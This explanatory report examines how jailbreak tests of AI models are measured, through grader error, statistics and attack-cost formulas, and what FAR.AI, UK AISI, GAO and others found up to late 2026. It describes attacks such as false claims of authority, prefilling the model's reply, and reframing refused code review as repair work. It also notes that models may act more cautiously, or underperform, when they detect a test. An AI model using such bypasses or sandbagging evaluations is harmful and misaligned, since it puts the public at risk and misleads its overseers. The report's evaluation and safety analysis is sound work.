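measured rate = a × (share of successes caught) + (1 − a) × (share of failures counted as successes)

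Suppose attacks actually succeed 10% of the time on model A and 15% of the time on model B. The grader correctly identifies 80% of the successes on both models. But model A tends to write long answers that sound willing but contain nothing useful, so the grader counts 12% of the failed attacks on model A as successes, compared with 2% on model B.

model A: 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.12 ≈ 19%

model B: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.02 ≈ 14%

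Changing the grader can make the safer model look worse. Mu didn't re-rank any models or attacks, but *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* warns that the choice of grader can reverse conclusions about which defences work. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested smaller models, found that a reported success rate can depend more on the grader than on the attack. Having several graders vote does not fully solve this problem, because Luo and Han found no grading strategy that clearly matches human judgement best.

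Jailbroken models often give empty answers. A model may agree enthusiastically and then give a vague outline, answer an easier question, or invent the details. Training for safe completions also makes results harder to interpret, because a model that gives general guidance and leaves out the dangerous part can look as if it has complied.

Timm and colleagues tried to deal with this by requiring an answer to pass three automatic checks. It had to comply with the request, stay on the subject, and contain at least half of the harmful points on a checklist for that request. To test this grader, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader counted a failure as a success only 2.3% of the time, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology.

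Those misses could keep an effective technique below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. If the grader missed successes at the average rate, a technique that worked on 95% of requests would score only about 73% (0.95 × 0.764). In biology, even a technique that worked every time would average about 67%. The real effect is probably smaller, since graders tend to miss borderline answers more than blatant ones, and ten biological jailbreaks did reach the threshold on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it appears.

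The FAR.AI labellers were experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology. For the technical requests, they were told to check whether an answer was specific enough for a subject expert to assess, not whether it was right. An answer with every quantity wrong could therefore count as a success. Only someone who knows the field can tell whether an answer is right, and checking a single one may take hours, so most tests can have experts review only a sample. Two specialists reviewed each of FAR.AI's technical requests, and even they sometimes disagreed about how harmful the ones on chemistry and explosives were.

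Regulators shouldn't assume that a jailbroken model's answers will be wrong. Some ways of disguising a request made Claude Opus 4 much less accurate, but Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research in which this loss of accuracy disappeared as models became more capable.

### What a run of failures can show

Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The usual way to find the highest plausible p is to set this to 5%:

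(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

A quick way to get the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower than 0.1%, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 0.1%. At that rate, a misuser who makes 1,000 attempts has a good chance of getting through:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

A program can make 1,000 attempts in an afternoon unless the developer limits or bans the account.

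The calculation also overstates the safeguards' strength, because real attempts are rarely independent. The testers might have made the 3,000 attempts by trying 30 techniques on 100 requests each. If a technique usually works on most requests or on none, they have in effect made only 30 observations. The rule of three then gives 3 ÷ 30, so as many as one in ten comparable techniques might work.

Some requests also succeed more often than others, and an average success rate hides this. Suppose 100 harmful requests have an average success rate of 1%, and a misuser tries each one 100 times. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the misuser will get answers to about 63 of them. If one request always succeeds and the others never do, the misuser will get an answer to only that one.

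In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts changed a great deal. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore have very different chances of success against two systems with the same single-try score.

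Chouldechova and colleagues also object to comparing results from different numbers of tries. Some studies report the average over all attempts, and others count a request as broken if any attempt worked. They liken comparing the two to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Xu and colleagues point out that a single run can mislead even when the definition is the same, because some attacks score well once and then fail to reproduce.

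An adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, because each one builds on the results of earlier ones. Someone guessing a four-digit code at random may need thousands of tries. If the lock showed which digits were right after each guess, ten tries would always be enough. A chatbot reveals much less, but a partial answer or a change in the wording of a refusal still helps an attacker choose what to try next. The attacker's chance of success can therefore rise with each attempt, and a tester who doesn't learn from failed attempts can't put an upper limit on that chance, however many attempts fail.

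More data still helps answer statistical questions. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI estimates the cost of breaking a model in two ways, and the better-known figures are simple averages. Using random search against Grok 4.5, FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks at an average cost of $58, which implies a total of about $3,650. But someone trying to misuse the model needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea.

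Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what it would cost to find the first one. They imagine an attacker who picks candidate attacks at random and tests each in two stages. The attacker first tries a candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. If it passes, the attacker runs a full test of 103 requests, and the search ends with the first candidate that works on at least 75% of them. The researchers chose 103 as the smallest number that can reliably distinguish a technique that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time.

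Slightly simplified, the expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (1 ÷ w) × d

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the first stage, w is the share that pass both, and d is a correction for near-duplicates. If all the successful candidates are different, d is 1, and it rises as they become more alike.

In an example with invented prices and pass rates, each attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first stage, one in 50 passes both, and d is 2.

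requests per candidate = 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5

cost per candidate = 17.5 × $0.05 ≈ $0.88

cost of finding one jailbreak = $0.875 × 50 × 2 = $87.50

FAR.AI used its real data for Grok 4.5 to calculate an attacker's costs, which were $102 for chemical weapons, $136 for radiological and nuclear weapons, $164 for explosives and $206 for cyberattacks. An attacker who skipped the first stage and ran the full test on every candidate would have paid between $719 and $954.

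When no candidate works, w is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then uses the rule of three again and assumes that the candidates it tested could have contained the equivalent of three successes. This gives the figure of more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure reflects the size of the test more than the strength of either model. FAR.AI gives the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found nothing. If it had tested ten times as many candidates and still found nothing, the minimum would have been about ten times as high with the same safeguards.

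The dollar amounts also depend on choices of method. For Grok 4.5, the middle estimate across the five areas is $129 if the first stage uses one request and $323 if it uses 30. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking deserves more confidence than the dollar amounts.

These prices leave out most of what an attack would cost a beginner. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, describes them as API credits, the fees for sending requests to the model. They don't cover FAR.AI's tools or the time needed to judge whether the answers are good. They may overstate an expert's costs, because they are calculated for an attacker who picks candidates at random and learns nothing from failures.

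### When a result stops holding

A test measures one version of a product at one time. FAR.AI tested the models in two separate weeks, starting on 29 June and 13 July 2026. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, so FAR.AI's biology result applies to the earlier version. The change may have strengthened or weakened the model's protection against attack, and only another test can show which.

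When a developer blocks the techniques that testers report, the final product differs from the one they tested. The fix can leave related techniques working or open a new gap, so testers should repeat the successful attacks afterward and try variations on them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge.

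Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. If a model were more cautious during testing, its safeguards would look stronger than they are, and if it performed below its real ability, the uplift would look too small. Extra caution is less of a problem in jailbreak tests than in tests of whether a model misbehaves unprompted, because a red-teamer's message can be identical to a misuser's, but it is more of a problem when testers use well-known public questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that access to a model's written reasoning can help testers tell whether a model that refuses or seems to perform poorly really lacks the ability.

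Secrecy makes results hard to check. FAR.AI removed details of the successful jailbreaks from its public report, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that it deliberately held some attacks back. This is reasonable because a full account would help misusers, but most outsiders can't repeat the test or judge whether the attacks were a fair selection. FAR.AI offers the complete report to governments, leading developers and established security researchers. To repeat the test, those recipients would also need continued access to the same version of each model. According to AI Frontiers, outside researchers who find a jailbreak often have no safe and reliable way to tell the developer.

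Even a careful, recent test that others have repeated can't prove that a model has no jailbreak. If testers find none, they have only failed "to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. Their failure is better evidence that the defense works if they tried hard. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took them just over seven hours, so they would have found nothing in a six-hour test.

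## What tests up to late 2026 have found

In May 2024, UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published tests of four publicly available language models, which it did not name. According to Engadget's *UK's AI Safety Institute easily jailbreaks major LLMs*, the testers used prompts from a standard evaluation framework and others they had written themselves. Each model answered at least a few harmful questions when asked plainly. Under fairly simple attacks, each answered 98% to 100% of the harmful questions.

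Since then, some products have become much harder to break, while others still give way to techniques that anyone can find online.

### Two years of government testing

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to that October. By then the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

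The newer model's safeguards took much longer to break. The two breaks Davies described took experts ten minutes and seven hours, a roughly fortyfold difference in effort between models released six months apart. Both were for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. The testers had to invent a new universal jailbreak to break the second model, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop one. It credits the improvement to added layers such as Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's training in safety reasoning, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

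The institute did not name the two systems, which may come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't show that any one company improved fortyfold. The testers measured whether the models complied but did not establish whether a novice could have used the answers.

Other products' safeguards remained much weaker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies estimated that breaking one developer's latest models took about five hours, while breaking another's took about 30 minutes. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute also found gaps in safeguards within single subjects, where a model would answer some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

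To test whether more capable models are better at resisting misuse, the institute used data from a public contest that it ran with Gray Swan. It compared each model's score on a set of difficult science questions with how often attacks on that model succeeded. The two were only weakly related, with an R² of 0.097, which means that differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Greater ability can even help an attacker, when a model understands an obscure language that the weaker system monitoring it does not. The institute concluded that resistance depends mainly on how much effort a developer puts into its safeguards.

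The same publication gives some evidence of what is at stake when safeguards fail. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 0.25, and the other group's would have been

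0.25 × 4.7 ≈ 1.18, which is a success rate of about 54%

In other studies by the institute, novices with access to a model also successfully carried out difficult laboratory tasks, which is harder than writing a protocol. Those who used the model more did better.

The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, though it doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It cites estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If those estimates are right, the buffer may last less than a year, and good safeguards on closed models can't extend it much.

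### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, and the models have done badly in several tests. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent its R1 model 50 common jailbreak prompts, and all 50 worked, as Fortune (2025) reported. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a later version, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests made with a common jailbreak technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

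Tech Jack Solutions points out that most of the independent jailbreak research on DeepSeek tested R1 or smaller models derived from it. DeepSeek has since released much stronger models, so headlines about "DeepSeek" can mislead.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI sent the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro plain requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every one. The researchers then tried three simple attacks through DeepSeek's official API, the interface that programs use to send requests to the model.

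| Attack | Attacker's time | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that someone had already shared on social media | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first of these attacks, written for the earlier model DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on V4-Pro without any changes. DeepSeek therefore either had not tried to fix a publicly known weakness or had tried and failed. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

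A tester who had sent only plain requests would have given V4-Pro a perfect score. The problem also isn't limited to private copies, because the researchers used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have added filters. It could still add them, but they would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI's next test found that protection against misuse varies among American models, although CAISI's comparison might suggest that they are generally well protected.

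### FAR.AI's comparison of closed models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues compared leading models from four American developers using 360 harmful requests. Half were technical questions that would be dangerous to answer whatever the reason for asking. The other half were less technical but openly stated a harmful purpose.

The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the technical questions and other open-weight models to rate the drafts, because closed models often refused. Someone intent on misuse could get the same kind of help without using a closed model.

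The table shows how many universal jailbreaks the researchers found among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an expert. The cost is the average per jailbreak found by random search.

| Model | Week of testing in 2026 | Random combinations that worked | Expert's combinations that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 July | 63 | 385 | $58 |
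| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Grok was even cheaper to break in some areas. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average cost of $24 for cyberattacks. Gemini looked fairly strong under random search, with fewer than 2% of the combinations working, but 46% of the expert's combinations worked. An attacker with some experience would therefore have found the two models closer in strength than the random search suggests.

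FAR.AI also tested some older versions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's good results were not limited to their newest models. Grok's protection changed unevenly between versions. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none worked on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more, so a test of biology alone would have given a misleading picture of the update.

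The zeros for Claude and GPT are good results, but they leave room for a great many undiscovered jailbreaks. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share that would. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so even a very low success rate could leave many that work:

0.003 × 100,000,000 = 300,000

Finding no universal jailbreaks of this kind in a sample this small is consistent with the model having none or having hundreds of thousands.

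The test also covers only one way of using a model. The researchers sent each attack as a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and graded the written answer. They did not give the models tools or have them carry out long tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether someone could misuse the same models as agents, for example to break into a network.

FAR.AI gave the affected companies full transcripts of the successful attacks. It argues that they could fix every weakness it found with defences that other developers already use, such as separate filters for requests and answers and systems that monitor a model's reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI had spent more than a year building such defences, which supports UK AISI's view that money and effort explain most of the differences between products.

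A person whom Claude refuses can still try Grok. Switching services carries some risk, since every failed attempt gives another company a chance to notice. But a misuser who starts with the weakest model may not need to switch, because a universal jailbreak can cost $58.

A separate ranking by F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, supports part of FAR.AI's result. In August 2026, F5 ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security among the models it tested and Grok 4.5 last. It also observed that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in ability but not in security.

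Such rankings go out of date quickly. F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranked a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third, ahead of Claude Opus 5. This may reflect a real improvement by Grok's developer, but one company's index can't establish that. FAR.AI's July figures don't apply to Grok 4.7 or to the newer Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Gray Swan's November score for GPT-6.2 Astra measures the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's protection, while FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks, so comparing the two can't show whether OpenAI's protection has improved since July.

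Claims from individual researchers are even harder to compare. In July 2026, a researcher known as Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. Without seeing it, outsiders can't check how many requests it works on, how useful the answers are, or whether developers have since blocked it.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, posed as members of the public and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack. All four did, each in under 12 hours. GAO withheld the prompts and the details of the plans from its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November.

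GAO chose the four platforms because they were the most widely used as of April 2026. With advice from experts, it chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and published the results under the letters A to D, so readers can't tell which results belong to which company's product.

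Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a commentary on the full report, says the investigators opened individual accounts under false identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They started with free accounts and later paid for some subscriptions to get higher usage limits. Each test would end when the platform produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without it. Every test took less than 12 working hours.

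The investigators first tried prompts prepared from published work, including material from the US standards agency NIST. These failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, adjusting each message to the platform's last reply and using common ways of getting past safeguards. This worked every time, within hours of the failed attempts. Anyone who had tested only the prepared prompts would have concluded that all four platforms were safe.

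Every platform refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at least once. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account only after the test had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error had caused this. By then the investigators had what they wanted, so late detection would have helped only if someone had used it to warn the police.

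GAO also checked the answers against the real world, which most jailbreak tests don't do. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies. They visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger any reporting rules. They did not build anything, and they could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out using what the platform had supplied, even if the attack might not succeed.

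The plans contained mistakes. One platform's plan had roads in the wrong places, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). In another case, the investigators found high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. Someone who visited the sites, as the investigators did, could have noticed and corrected such errors.

### How much GAO's result proves

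GAO tested each platform only once, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported. One success is enough to show that a platform can fail, but it says little about how often it would. The four results together say somewhat more. If every platform had the same chance p of giving way in a test like this, the chance that all four would do so is p⁴. Setting that to 5% gives the lowest plausible value:

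p⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.47

On that reading, persistent investigators would succeed about half the time or more. The calculation assumes the four tests were independent and equally difficult, which is doubtful because they covered two different scenarios and probably used similar methods.

It is also unclear how much the platforms added to what the investigators could have found themselves. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms saved time by assembling viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A comparison group doing the same task with only a search engine would have tested that estimate. Even so, saving weeks of work matters for someone who might otherwise give up or be noticed by the police.

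In their replies, the companies mostly described what had changed since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. These replies may all be accurate, but GAO would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the newer products resist the same approach.

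OpenAI's reply contains the most informative figure. The company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and judged that three of them fell short of its current policies:

3 ÷ 325 ≈ 0.9%

By that measure, more than 99% of ChatGPT's responses were acceptable in a test that ended with a viable attack plan. If the three bad responses contained the essential help, even a failure rate below 1% was too high. If the investigators instead assembled much of the plan from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable, a stricter version of the existing filters might not have helped, because each answer was harmless on its own. Brinsa draws this second lesson and argues that a reviewer has to judge the whole conversation.

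OpenAI and GAO also applied different standards. OpenAI checked whether each response complied with its policy, while GAO checked whether someone could use the complete set of responses to carry out an attack. A product can pass the first test and fail the second, so a regulator can't rely on counts of policy violations to assess misuse.

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested chatbots by asking directly for help with violence, without trying to get past the safeguards. This shows what an impulsive person might get on a first try. A chatbot that did well could still fail GAO's test, because the four platforms GAO tested all refused at first.

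### Why Claude held in one test and failed in another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in two versions of Claude. A few months earlier, GAO's investigators had got Claude to help plan an attack. These results are compatible because the tests differed in almost every important respect.

| | FAR.AI | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Claude | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Not disclosed, but earlier than Fable 5 |
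| Harm | Technical help with weapons of several kinds and with cyberattacks | A plan for a bombing or for an attack on the grid |
| Attacker | Fixed combinations of known techniques | People who adapted to each reply |
| Failure | One technique works on more than 75% of the requests in an area | The platform gives enough information for a viable plan |

The version matters because Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June 2026, after GAO's tests. There has also been more than one version of Fable 5 itself. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to a jailbreak soon after the launch. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic then dealt with a reported jailbreak and made the model available again on 1 July. FAR.AI tested it two weeks later, so its good result applies to the repaired version, not the one first released.

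The difference in harm may matter even more. FAR.AI excluded from its technical questions any request that someone could make harmless by rewording it. The researchers give the example of a question about getting a gun for a shooting, which becomes an ordinary question once the person leaves out the purpose. Excluding such requests makes the test easier to grade, because no good reason for asking could excuse an answer to the questions that remain. But a plan like those in GAO's test also requires ordinary facts about places, dates and products. Developers can't block all questions about such facts without making a chatbot useless, and classifiers trained on the technical details of weapons are unlikely to flag them.

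FAR.AI's test included explosives, so the two tests may partly overlap. GAO hasn't disclosed whether Claude's scenario involved the bomb or the grid, so it's impossible to tell how much.

The two results would have differed even if everything else had been the same, because the tests had different pass marks. If an attacker got answers to a third of FAR.AI's questions on explosives, FAR.AI would not count that as a universal jailbreak, but GAO would have counted it as a success if those answers were enough for one plan. FAR.AI's definition is closer to what a misuser needs for a pathogen that takes months of difficult laboratory work, while GAO's is closer for a simple attack that uses public information.

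So "Claude resists jailbreaks" and "Claude helped plan an attack" can both be true. A regulator deciding whether to allow a particular model would need to know which product the tester used, what the tester asked for, and how much help counted as failure. For terrorism by simple means, GAO's result is more worrying because it took no special skill to get and might not change with better protection against biological or chemical misuse.

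### Misuse by real offenders

Real cases of misuse are the best check on whether testers are worrying about the right things, but they are harder to interpret than tests because outsiders rarely see the conversations.

The most serious documented cases involve computer crime. In September 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers directed Claude to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack campaign against 30 organisations, largely without human help. Friedman (2025), in *Senators urge NCD Cairncross to lead in coordinating government response*, reported on a letter about the campaign from US senators Hassan and Ernst to the National Cyber Director. The senators quoted Anthropic's account of how Claude had mapped a complete network and identified valuable systems in it, such as databases.

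This case differs from most jailbreak tests because the hackers wanted the model to do the work, and written instructions were only a small part of what they got. FAR.AI's test graded single answers, so it would not have measured that kind of misuse. The hackers were also already highly skilled, and their uplift came from having a system that could work through many targets quickly.

Criminals have begun to use models for harder tasks too. In June 2026, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that a criminal group had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, a way of attacking a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. It was the only confirmed case that the witness's organisation had seen, although the witness inferred that states were doing similar work. Until recently, finding new flaws took highly skilled people, so even one confirmed case is significant,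 though it doesn't show how common the practice is.

ABC News reported that the FBI found intruders had used an open-source AI tool to automate their attacks. If such a tool runs on an open-weight model, the filters and account bans of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI don't affect it.

There are fewer details about physical violence. ABC News, in its article on GAO's tests, reported that authorities say gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. Timm and colleagues cite other cases of individuals using models to plan bombings and terrorist groups using them in combat and daily operations. These reports establish that violent people use chatbots, but not that the attackers got past any safeguards or would have failed without the help. Someone planning a shooting can ask many questions that any chatbot would answer, and the GAO tests suggest that such information can be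 enough.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. The failure might be evidence that the safeguards worked, but the users could also have failed for lack of materials, equipment or practical skill, even if the model had answered every question.

The confirmed cases of misuse so far fit the test results fairly well. People misusing models have had the most success in cybercrime, where models can do much of the work, and in simple attacks that rely on public information. None of the cases involved a completed biological or chemical weapon, which developers have built their strongest safeguards to prevent. The safeguards may be part of the reason, but so may the difficulty of the laboratory work and the small number of people who want to attempt it.

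## How a reported jailbreak was handled: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later a US government order led the company to switch the model off, and it stayed off until 1 July. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The order followed reports of a jailbreak that officials considered a threat to national security but Anthropic considered minor.

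### From release to shutdown

The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. It had given an earlier version of Mythos to a growing list of organisations, including a foreign telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off that company's access when asked. The administration still threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before the jailbreak, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

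Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

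A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because US rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone.

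An export order was an odd response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The order also covered Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards by design, so a way past those safeguards did not make Mythos 5 more dangerous. Officials may have had another reason for including it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that they acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when it discussed the jailbreak.

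The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Under the letter, using a model over the internet counted as an export, although the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely did not. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

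### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon's paper is not public. The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked to review it and who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it wrote the repairs when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test whether a repair works.

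Security teams write such tests every day, but a test that triggers a flaw can also show an attacker how to use it. Amazon's concerns centred on these tests, known as proofs of concept, according to people familiar with the concerns cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, so the first statement had made the finding sound milder than it was.

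Administration officials described something much worse, telling reporters that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

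No published evidence shows that the technique went that far. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. But as Moussouris described it, the technique did not unlock Mythos's unusual ability to find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack on its own. The other companies' findings might have been more serious, but they are not public either.

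The choice of test code also limits what Amazon's result can prove. A model may find a publicly known flaw because its training text described it. Planted flaws avoid that problem, but they may be easier to find than an undiscovered flaw in software that experts have checked for years.

Moussouris denies that the technique was a bypass, because repairing code is legitimate work. It was a bypass by the usual definition, since Fable did a task under one description that it had refused under another. Anthropic says this happened because the task fell within Fable's safety margin. If so, the researchers got past a safeguard but gained little.

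### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable had found. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Such a jailbreak would get the lowest rating on the severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards.

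About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signers use other models at work, so their letter is good evidence of what those models can do. It is weaker evidence of what Amazon found, since Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper.

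Officials judged the jailbreak by the abilities of the model behind the safeguards, whereas Anthropic judged it by its output. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats, because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. On this view, a gap in Fable's safeguards matters more than the same gap in a weaker model's, regardless of what the reported jailbreak produced.

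Testers could have settled much of this by taking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't, trying them on Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, and counting how many it completed. Anthropic's view would be much stronger if Fable 5 had completed none, while several successes would have justified the officials' alarm. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

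A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, a news site relaying Politico's reporting. No public account describes what the agency tested. Anthropic never disputed that the technique worked, but an NSA finding that it gave Mythos-level help would contradict the company's conclusion.

### Whether Anthropic responded quickly enough

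The administration's account comes from a public post by Sacks and from unnamed officials and others who spoke to Axios and Fox Business. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. Much of Anthropic's side comes from unnamed people close to the company.

| | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Officials made clear that Fable would be the first test of the new executive order on AI | The company told officials about the release several times and received explicit approval |
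| First contact on 12 June | Officials spent hours trying to get the company to withdraw the model | Officials called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat |
| Reaching the chief executive, Dario Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
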